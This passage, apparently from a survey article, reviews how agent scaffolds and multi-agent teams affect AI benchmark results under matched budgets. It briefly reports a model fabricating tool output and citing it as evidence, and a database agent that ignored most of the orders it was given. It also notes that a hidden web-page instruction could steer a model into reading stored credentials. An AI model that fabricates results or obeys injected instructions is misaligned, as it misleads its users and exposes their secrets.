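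Outside software also controls part of the process. In Search-R1, it limits the number of searches and, if the model writes neither a valid search nor an answer, inserts a sentence telling the model to think again. Such a system is more unified than a set of separately designed modules, but it isn't a single inference process, because the run depends on text that the model didn't write.

A model that has learned to use a tool may act as if it has the tool even when it doesn't. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that was trained only on solutions that used Python and then had to work without it. The model wrote a program anyway, made up the output and treated it as evidence. According to this output, 31 cannot be made by adding and subtracting exactly four powers of two, although 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31. The model invented more results in the same way, then repeated nearly the same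 line over 1,500 times until it ran out of tokens.

Developers can also train a model to divide up work. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in 2026, can direct what the company calls an agent swarm. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train one model, the orchestrator, to split a task into parts and give them to sub-agents that work in parallel. Moonshot kept the sub-agents' weights fixed during this training, which made it easier to tell whether a good result came from how the orchestrator divided the work. Early in training, Moonshot also gave the orchestrator a bonus for working in parallel, then gradually phased it out so that only the results counted. Each sub-agent still has its own context, and the orchestrator has to rely on the sub-agents' reports.

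## How much the scaffold changes results

A trained model can decide when to call a tool, but it still needs a scaffold to run the tool, keep the history and stop the work when the budget runs out. The same model can get very different scores in different scaffolds. When a model fails a task, developers need to know whether the model or the scaffold caused the failure.

### The parts of a scaffold

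*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names the usual parts of a scaffold as the management of prompts, memory and tools, plus security and control. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) give a longer list in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*. Together the two lists cover:

- a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, with limits on tokens, time or cost
- tools, such as a terminal, a file editor or a search engine
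- prompts, including documents that explain how to do a particular kind of task
- rules for what the model sees at each step, when to compact the context and what to store elsewhere
- further model calls, for example to criticise a draft or to vote among several attempts
- permissions, which determine what the model may read, change or run

To measure a scaffold's effect, researchers have to change the scaffold and keep everything else the same. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, define the best scaffold for a fixed model as the one with the highest expected score:

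H\* = argmax E[r(τ, x)].

Here x is a task, τ is the record of one attempt at it in scaffold H, and r is the score for that attempt. The effect of switching scaffolds is the difference between their expected scores.

Comparisons between scaffolds also have to use the same budget, since a scaffold that lets the model work ten times as long may do better for that reason alone. Replacing a scaffold usually changes the loop, the tools and the prompts at once, so a difference in scores doesn't show which part caused it.

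### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Few published scores compare models using the same scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) looked at earlier results on nine agent benchmarks. Only two had same-scaffold results for four or more of the models the researchers were interested in. They built the leaderboard, known as HAL, to fill this gap, and ran agents 21,730 times at a cost of about $40,000.

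They also wrote a "generalist" scaffold with the same tools and prompts for every kind of task, and compared it with scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, where agents fix reported problems in real software, it was more accurate in 11 of 12. But the generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

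Gundlach and colleagues analysed HAL data on 18 models. For each scaffold, they plotted the best accuracy available at each price. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist one for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in those cases would be worth roughly two years of progress.

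These results seem to conflict because they measure different things. Kapoor and colleagues compared the cost of running the same model in each scaffold, regardless of accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of reaching the same accuracy, which may require a much more expensive model in the generalist scaffold. Part of the hundredfold saving may therefore come from using a cheaper model. One of Kapoor and colleagues' own examples has the same problem. On a web-browsing benchmark, one scaffold running GPT-5 cost $171, while another running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 for nearly the same accuracy.

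Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. Their prediction of scores from price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52 percent of the variance, and adding the scaffold's identity improved it more than adding the model's identity did.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so the regression could fit each one to that benchmark. Each model, however, got a single number for all benchmarks. Better models also tend to cost more, so controlling for price removes some of the models' contribution. The researchers call the work a first pass. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance.

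The measured effect of a scaffold also depends on the baseline. The baseline here, HAL's generalist agent, can already write and run Python, and Gundlach and colleagues note that many scaffolds would look far better compared with a baseline without tools. They have too little data over time to say whether scaffolds have improved or how much better scaffolds could get.

Scaffolds don't help all models equally. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, a scaffold that has the model debug its own programs made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and reasoning, a specialised research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Model rankings under the two scaffolds tested on GAIA had a Kendall correlation (τ) of only 0.17. This means that two randomly chosen models have about a 58 percent chance, or (1 + τ)/2,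 of keeping the same order under both scaffolds, compared with 50 percent if the rankings were unrelated.

Other evidence suggests rankings are more stable than this. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores shifted between scaffolds but the agents' order stayed about the same.

### Coding agents with similar scores and different costs

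Studies of popular coding scaffolds have found small differences in accuracy and large differences in token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. For the same model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. The number of tokens used per solved task differed up to 40-fold.

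Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. In OpenCode, for instance, agents tended to get stuck in idle loops or run out of time.

imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* reports a similar test. imec, a Belgian research centre, ran two open models in three coding scaffolds with default settings, on 64 programming tasks. The costs below are for renting the processors, divided by the number of tasks solved.

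| Scaffold | Qwen3.8-27B, solved | Qwen3.8-27B, cost per solved task | GLM-5.3-Flash, solved | GLM-5.3-Flash, cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31 of 64 | $0.29 | 33 of 64 | $0.69 |
| Claude Code | 33 of 64 | $0.31 | 32 of 64 | $1.41 |
| Pi | 28 of 64 | $0.36 | 32 of 64 | $1.41 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved one more task than Claude Code, even though it used 192 million input tokens and Claude Code used 480 million. Pi's results are somewhat inflated because imec excluded runs in which its agents got stuck repeating themselves until they hit a four-hour limit.

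With 50 or 64 tasks, a gap of a few points could easily be chance, and a real effect of that size could go unnoticed. The differences in token use are too large to dismiss as chance, and they matter for capability ceilings when tokens are limited. If a developer allows a million tokens per task, a scaffold that needs 100,000 tokens per solved task stays well within the limit, but one that needs 40 times as many will usually run out before the work is done.

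The scaffolds in these two studies are all general-purpose coding agents that give the model much the same access to files and a terminal, which may be why accuracy varied so little. The scaffolds HAL compared differed more in tools and specialisation.

### The 28-point difference on GAIA

Starace's study of GAIA is the most carefully planned of these comparisons, with hypotheses registered before the runs began. It tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each:

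1. ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between planning and acting.
2. Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one model call writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third decides whether the answer is good enough.
3. Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh context.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, leaving out attempts that a software error had interrupted.

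| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus showed the largest difference, scoring 28 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct. The difference falls to 14 points if attempts interrupted by an error count as wrong. The error affected only the Claude models and appeared when the software had removed older web addresses from a long context. The interrupted attempts were therefore probably harder than average, so leaving them out may inflate the scores of the two planning scaffolds. The true difference is likely between 14 and 28 points.

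ReAct also had different tools. It gave the model a web browser, while the other two scaffolds gave it a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct mix the effects of the tools and the loop. The Claude models may simply have been worse at operating the browser.

The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so they make a cleaner comparison. Opus's score differed by only 1 point between them, but Haiku's differed by 26 and Gemini's by 11, in opposite directions. How a scaffold divides up the work can therefore make a large difference by itself, though it made almost none for Opus, the strongest Claude model.

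All the models ran with reasoning turned off. A separate planning call may partly replace the reasoning a model would otherwise do in its chain of thought, so these differences could be smaller with reasoning turned on.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Older models sometimes gained a great deal from a better scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues reported in 2025, according to Starace, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the full SWE-bench Verified software benchmark with little effort to improve its performance, and 62.2 percent with more. If better models need less help, such differences should shrink over time.

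Starace expected more capable models to be less sensitive to the scaffold, but concluded that the results contradicted this because Opus had the largest difference. That conclusion depends on the ReAct results, where the tools were different. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, scores on the harder questions differed by 26 points for Haiku, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which fits Starace's original hypothesis. On the easier questions, Haiku's score differed by 25 points and every other model's by 3 or fewer. Gemini's 11-point difference on the harder questions doesn't fit the pattern, and two scaffolds are not enough to establish a trend.

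METR (2026) tested whether two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, would lengthen the time horizons it measures for models. METR's own scaffolds are fairly general. One is a plain ReAct loop, and the other, Triframe, generates several possible actions at each step and has the model rate them. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts, and each was optimised by its developer for that developer's models.

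METR resampled its results to see how often each scaffold did better. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, so the two were practically tied. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its estimated time horizon.

The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, when no user was present to reply. Opus in Claude Code once stuck to a four-step plan and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. The comparison is still good evidence that a simple loop can match a sophisticated scaffold on long software tasks if both let the model run code, but it doesn't show that the model could do these tasks without the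 loop.

Gundlach and colleagues compared Claude Code with HAL's scaffolds rather than METR's, and it looked much better in their data, with exceptionally high scores on CORE-Bench Hard.

Anthropic has described removing part of one of its scaffolds as its models improved. The scaffold built whole applications without human help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early when it judged that its context window was nearly full, a behavior the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so the scaffold cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. The behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineer in charge removed the resets.

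The scaffold also made the model build one feature at a time. After Opus 4.6 was released, the engineer removed this rule too, and the model still worked coherently. He kept a planning step, because without it the model started building right away and produced applications with fewer features. He also kept a separate evaluator to test the finished application, but it was worth running only for tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

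The engineer first tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting many parts at once. Performance fell and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he then removed them one at a time. These are one developer's judgements about a few applications, without a benchmark, but he gave specific reasons for removing specific parts. His judgements support Noam Brown's prediction that better models will make hand-built scaffolds obsolete, at least for some parts.

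### Scaffolds designed by a model

People don't have to design scaffolds by hand. In Meta-Harness, the system built by Lee and colleagues, a coding agent rewrites the scaffold around another model whose weights stay fixed:

1. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, reads a folder with the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold tried so far.
2. It looks for the causes of failures and writes a new scaffold as a Python program.
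3. The system tests the new scaffold on a set of practice tasks and adds the results to the folder.
4. After about 20 rounds, the researchers test the best scaffolds on tasks that the agent has never seen.

In one experiment, the fixed model, GPT-OSS-120B, sorted texts into categories after seeing labelled examples. The scaffold controlled which information from the examples went into the prompt. Average accuracy was 27.4 percent without examples, 40.9 percent with ACE, the best scaffold designed by people, and 48.6 percent with the Meta-Harness scaffold. The Meta-Harness scaffold also added less than a quarter as many tokens to the context as ACE. Most of its gain over ACE came from predicting criminal charges in legal cases, where accuracy rose from 29 to 45 percent. On a chemistry task it did slightly worse than ACE.

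Access to the full logs of earlier attempts made a large difference. When the agent could see only the code and scores from those attempts, the median accuracy of its scaffolds on the practice tasks was 34.6 percent. Adding summaries of the logs raised this to 34.9 percent, and providing the full logs raised it to 50.0 percent.

Meta-Harness also found a scaffold for mathematics that retrieves material relevant to each problem. It raised accuracy on 200 Olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 percentage points across five models not used in the search, so it probably does more than correct the quirks of one model. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6 percent on TerminalBench-2, a test of work in a computer terminal, which was the highest score for any agent using that model.

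Other automatically designed scaffolds transfer less well between models. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes one study in which different models made completely different changes to the same initial scaffold, and another in which the best scaffold did poorly with the wrong model.

GPT-OSS-120B and Haiku 4.5 are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so the same search may produce smaller gains for a leading model. But better models also improve the search. Lee and colleagues believe it became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents improved. Much of Sutton's objection to hand-built structure does not apply to this approach, because a general search finds the design.

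### Parts that go out of date and parts that last

Anthropic's engineer writes that every part of a scaffold "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". This fits the context resets and the rule about building one feature at a time, both of which made up for a weakness in the model. Such a part loses its value once the weakness is gone, and it may do harm, as when Gowda's hand-built software lowered strong models' scores at choosing an editing operation.

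The description fits a database or a log less well, because even a better model can't work out for itself the information they supply.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes a similar distinction in the design of a commercial service. The company says the resets were "dead weight" by the time of Opus 4.5, and it expects the loop around the model to keep changing. It has therefore separated the loop from two parts it expects to last: a permanent log of everything that happened and an isolated sandbox where the model can run code. If the loop crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event. Compaction also no longer destroys information, because the model can reread the original text in the log.

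Permissions may become more important as models improve. In Anthropic's earlier design, the model's code ran in the same sandbox as the passwords and access tokens for outside services, so a malicious instruction hidden in a web page might have led the model to read them. Restricting what each token could do would have helped only if the model couldn't find a harmful use for a restricted token. The company decided it was unsafe to assume this as models became more capable, so it moved the tokens where code in the sandbox couldn't reach them.

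Some parts of a scaffold belong in both groups. A code interpreter, for example, makes up for unreliable arithmetic, but it also means that even a reliable model doesn't have to work through long calculations itself.

### What a low score can show

A low score in one scaffold doesn't establish a ceiling even for that model, because the model might succeed in another scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme example. According to Starace, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason, and spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for just two models.

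Some failures have little to do with ability. On three HAL benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents encountered an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 percent of the tasks they failed, though the obstacle may not always have caused the failure. In another case, the benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if agents couldn't find it, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the scoring software marked these explanations as wrong answers. METR had to rescore some runs because its software had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks.

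A scaffold can also inflate a score. Kapoor and colleagues threw out all their results for one customer-service scaffold after finding that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

Gundlach and colleagues recommend different tests for different purposes. To predict how a model will perform in a product, testers should use the scaffold the product will use. To find out the most a model can do, they should try several scaffolds and take the best result. But the highest of several noisy scores is probably partly luck, so testers should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and test it on another, as Lee and colleagues did. If a model still fails with many good scaffolds and a generous budget, that is reasonable evidence of a ceiling on what current models can do.

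## One agent or several under the same budget

Two of the scaffolds that Starace tested split a task among several calls to one model. Multi-agent systems go further and run several agents that exchange messages. Several agents can read more text and make more attempts than one, but they also use more tokens. To find out whether dividing the work itself helps, researchers have to give a single agent the same budget.

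### Common arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a system as a single agent if one model instance makes all the decisions in one loop, even if it uses tools and criticises its own work. They distinguish four kinds of team:

1. Independent: the agents work without any contact, and software joins their outputs together.
2. Centralised: one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work, then reads and checks the results.
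3. Decentralised: every agent can send messages to every other. The usual form is debate, in which agents answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds.
4. Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the work, but some agents can also message each other.

### Why teams often look better than they are

In 2025, Anthropic described a centralised research system in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for different parts of an answer at the same time. The company reported a large gain over a single agent, but the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat (cited by Kim and colleagues). Anthropic attributes much of the gain to the extra computation, according to *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token* (Tran and Kiela, 2026). A single agent with as many tokens might therefore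 have done as well.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) cites a 2025 study of debate by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 combinations of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5 percent. But a majority vote among the answers the five agents gave before debating was right 74.7 percent of the time, so skipping the debate would have used less compute and been more accurate.

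The same paper audits nine studies with 516 team configurations. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared when the team was compared with a vote among several separate answers. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points behind such votes or single agents with a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so this average may not represent the field.

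Counting model calls also understates what a debate costs, because the agents have to read each other's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

separate answers, where r is the share of a separate answer's tokens that the model writes (the rest is the prompt). Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls. If r is one half, they use as many tokens as 35 separate answers, so a fair opponent is a vote among 35.

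### 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same tools and prompts and roughly the same budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's average score.

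| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (work in a terminal) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |

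The 80.8 percent gain on financial analysis is a relative increase, from 34.9 to 63.1 percent of tasks. Decentralised teams had the largest gains on office tasks (5.6 percent) and web research (9.2 percent). Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, performance fell by 0.3 percent.

Financial analysis divides well among several agents. One can follow the news about a merger while another reads regulatory filings and a third studies the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful, while the messages between agents used up tokens.

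The researchers report that every arrangement used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. They also report that single agents and centralised teams both succeeded on about 46 percent of tasks, but that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token. The centralised teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, presumably because the researchers did not count the teams' messages when they matched the budgets. With this larger budget, the teams' losses count more heavily against them, and their gain on financial analysis is less impressive.

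The study's best-known finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45 percent. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026 with the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The threshold comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 · P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to about 45 percent.

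Both coefficients are uncertain. The first could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, so the real threshold may be well above or below 45 percent. The second is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark, and the researchers call it a directional pattern. Chance can also produce such a pattern, because a lucky run by the single agent raises its score and shrinks the team's apparent gain. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of models and benchmarks, but each combination had only 20 tasks, and the regression had used the same data.

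The full regression has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means it accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in scores on configurations held back from the fit. A four-parameter version, based on the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so the measurements of how agents coordinate add almost nothing to the score predictions. The regression is better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one for 87 percent of the held-back configurations.

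Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the answer. These figures are estimates from run records of how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, not counts of failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53 percent.

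### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect no gain from a team. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that the agents in a team pass on. If the agents write the messages from C alone, the three form a chain, Y – C – M, in which M can carry information about Y only by way of C. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then says that

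I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A summary of a document can leave out a relevant detail but can't add one.

The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than with M. If the last agent in a team reads M and answers by some rule, a single agent with C could write the same messages itself and apply the same rule. It would be right just as often, and might do better with a rule that uses C directly. For the same reason, a team of identical models without tools can do nothing in principle that one model can't, provided that the one model has a long enough context window to write out every member's part.

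The inequality doesn't take a budget into account, however. An agent that imitates a team has to write all of the team's messages, and the lowest possible error rate is that of an ideal reader who draws every conclusion from C without effort. By the same inequality, written reasoning can't add information to a prompt either, yet it made models much more accurate at mathematics in Kurtulush's tests. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem and points out that it doesn't determine whether debating or voting makes better use of the same number of tokens.

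The chain also breaks when agents gather new observations. If one member of a team opens a web page that the single agent never saw, its message can contain information not in C. A single agent with the same browser could also open the page, so the team has an advantage only if the single agent lacks the time or room to read everything.

Tran and Kiela discuss another exception themselves. Models use long contexts imperfectly, as the tests of context rot showed, so a real agent works with a degraded version of C. The inequality doesn't determine whether this degraded version or M contains more usable information. If each agent in a team reads a short passage carefully, their messages may preserve facts that one agent would overlook in a long text.

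Their experiments stay close to the theorem's conditions. Four models answered questions from the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. A single agent could spend its whole allowance of thinking tokens in one call, while five kinds of team had to divide the same allowance. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29.0 percent and a team whose agents debated averaged 37.0 percent. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent, the debating team 38.0 percent, and a team that split the question into parallel subtasks 34.2 percent. The researchers report that at every budget above the lowest, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

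"Outperform" in the paper's title is therefore a little strong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the teams were only 0.7 percentage points behind on average across all the budgets. A single agent and a team with the same token limit also don't always do the same amount of thinking. Gemini models tended to stop well short of the limit in a single call, and they did more thinking when a team called them several times. On FRAMES with a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0 percent in a debate and 60.0 percent alone.

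### Evidence for teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and estimated how much processor time each method needed. In one method, mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer the question, then a second layer of copies reads all those answers and writes improved ones. After a few such layers, one last copy writes the final answer.

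With up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, the best scores were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 64.3% |
| Majority vote among 10 chains | 68.7% |
| Debate, 4 agents and 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 copies and 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting stopped improving at about ten chains, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest size tested. But each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is suggestive at best. The model also had no reasoning training, and the researchers say reasoning models might give different results. A larger model helped more than a team did. No arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter version reached 53 percent, even with more computation than the larger model needed for one chain.

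Proof search seems well suited to teams of agents, because software can check each piece. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes programs and proves them correct in the formal language Lean. In the team version, one agent writes the program and its loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. Software splits the remaining proof obligations into subgoals, and other agents try to prove them in parallel. If an agent decides that its subgoal is unprovable, it requests a change to the program, and the system keeps the finished proofs that still apply.

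The alternative was a single agent that wrote everything itself and revised it after reading Lean's error messages. It had 16 separate attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on Verina, a program verification benchmark.

| Model | Single agent, 16 attempts of up to 32 turns | Team, up to 128 agents with 8 turns each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1 | 66.7 |
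| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 |

The team of agents did better than the single agent only with Gemini, even though the team was allowed twice as many turns in total. The evidence that the team scales to larger problems comes from sorting algorithms, where it kept making progress over hundreds of model calls and verified Heapsort. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

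### Studies that find no gain

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all using the same 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic procedure improved their prompts by trying new versions, with the same total number of model calls for the single agent and the team.

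On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the team solved 76.9 percent of 134 tasks and the single agent solved 75.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The "equal cost" in the title applies only to improving the prompts; in the final test, the team made 32 calls per task and the single agent made 18. The prompt-improvement procedure left the planner and the critic with empty prompts, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. A model this small may not be able to play several distinct roles, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

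Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested whether the 45 percent rule also holds for customer service. In about 7,950 simulated conversations, agents handled requests to an airline, a shop and a phone company. The study compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of models and companies, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Even without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

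This is stronger evidence against one design than against teams in general. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of the orders it received to change records. The researchers built a fix but didn't rerun the main tests with it. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. In the combination that ended in a tie, switching that model gave the team a 10-point lead.

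### Why the results differ

"The same budget" means something different in each of these studies.

| Study | Held equal | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Maximum iterations, average reasoning tokens | Turns (about 7 for one agent, 28 for a centralised team) |
| Tran and Kiela | Limit on thinking tokens | Prompts, final answers, thinking actually done |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated processor time, roughly | Number and length of answers |
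| Gloeckle and colleagues | No single resource | Turns (up to 512 for the single agent, 1,024 for the team) |
| Dylan and colleagues | Model calls for improving prompts | Model calls in the final test |
| Yang and Shi | Limit on tokens written | Tokens read |

The result can depend on whether the budget counts all tokens or only the tokens written. In a pilot for the customer-service study, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching all tokens would therefore have penalised the team mainly for giving each member its own prompt. Matching only the tokens written leaves out the cost of reading those prompts, which the operator still has to pay.

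Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, offer a theory of when a team should win even if the budgets really are equal. It covers yes-or-no tasks and describes an agent by its edge μ over a coin toss, so that the agent is right with probability (1 + μ)/2. With a budget x, a single agent has an edge of about k·x^β, where k is a constant and β measures how quickly more computation helps. If N agents share a budget B, each has an edge of k·(B/N)^β. Combining their votes multiplies this edge by about N^s, where s depends on how well the team is organised. Leaving out the cost of messages, the team's edge is

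k · B^β · N^(s − β),

and a single agent's is k·B^β. The team wins if s is greater than β.

Suppose three agents are each right 55 percent of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right 57.5 percent of the time, so the edge (the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong) grows by half, from 0.10 to 0.15. Using three agents is then worthwhile only if tripling one agent's budget would increase its edge by less than half. The two extra agents add nothing if all three make the same mistakes, or if whoever counts the votes misreads one in six votes, which lowers the majority's accuracy back to 55 percent.

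The context window also limits the team. An orchestrator with a million-token window can't fit 1,000 reports of 2,000 tokens each. It needs a layer of agents below it to summarise them, and each layer can lose information. Without this limit, the theory supports Tran and Kiela's view that one reader should see everything.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions, but it fits some of the benchmark results. The theory treats extra votes as one way to spend a single agent's budget, and on MMLU-Pro extra votes soon stopped helping, while larger mixtures of agents still improved. Kim's finding about strong single agents fits less clearly, because β measures how quickly an agent improves, not how good it already is.

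### When dividing the work helps

Using several agents helps most clearly when the parts of a task don't need each other's intermediate results, as in financial analysis. When each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft, the agents either wait for each other or work from outdated information. This dependence matters more than difficulty. Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), yet centralised teams scored 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis and 50 percent lower on PlanCraft.

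A team can also help when there is more relevant material than one agent can read or use well. But if the material fits comfortably into one context window, splitting it up can greatly reduce accuracy and use many more tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with four-option questions whose clues pointed to the right answer only when combined. A single agent with all the clues got 92.5 percent right, using 777 tokens. Five agents running the same model, each with some of the clues, debated and got 18 percent right, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, using about 23,600 tokens. They rarely mentioned everything they knew. Voting without discussion got only 1 percent right for a similar number of tokens. The debate's higher score doesn't show that the agents learned from each other, because a debate in which they received messages about unrelated questions scored 25 percent, though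 it used more tokens. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may share clues better.

Reliable outside checks can keep one agent's wrong result from reaching the rest of the team, as MAKER's step-by-step voting did for the Tower of Hanoi. But a single agent can use the same checks, and with Lean's error messages it did better than the team for three of the four models.

Agents that make different mistakes should do better together than copies of one model, but there is little evidence of this so far. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of mixed models on web research, the centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams of only the stronger model, and the decentralised teams scored 2 points higher.

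Finally, a team can finish sooner because several agents can search or write at the same time. That may be worth the extra tokens to somebody waiting for an answer. Speed matters most for projects that would take a single agent weeks, such as building a whole program, which teams of agents have done.

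## Large projects built by AI systems

Since January 2026, companies have described several programs of 100,000 lines or more that AI agents wrote within days or weeks. Programs of this size have thousands of interdependent parts, so they test the claim about complex projects more directly than most benchmarks.

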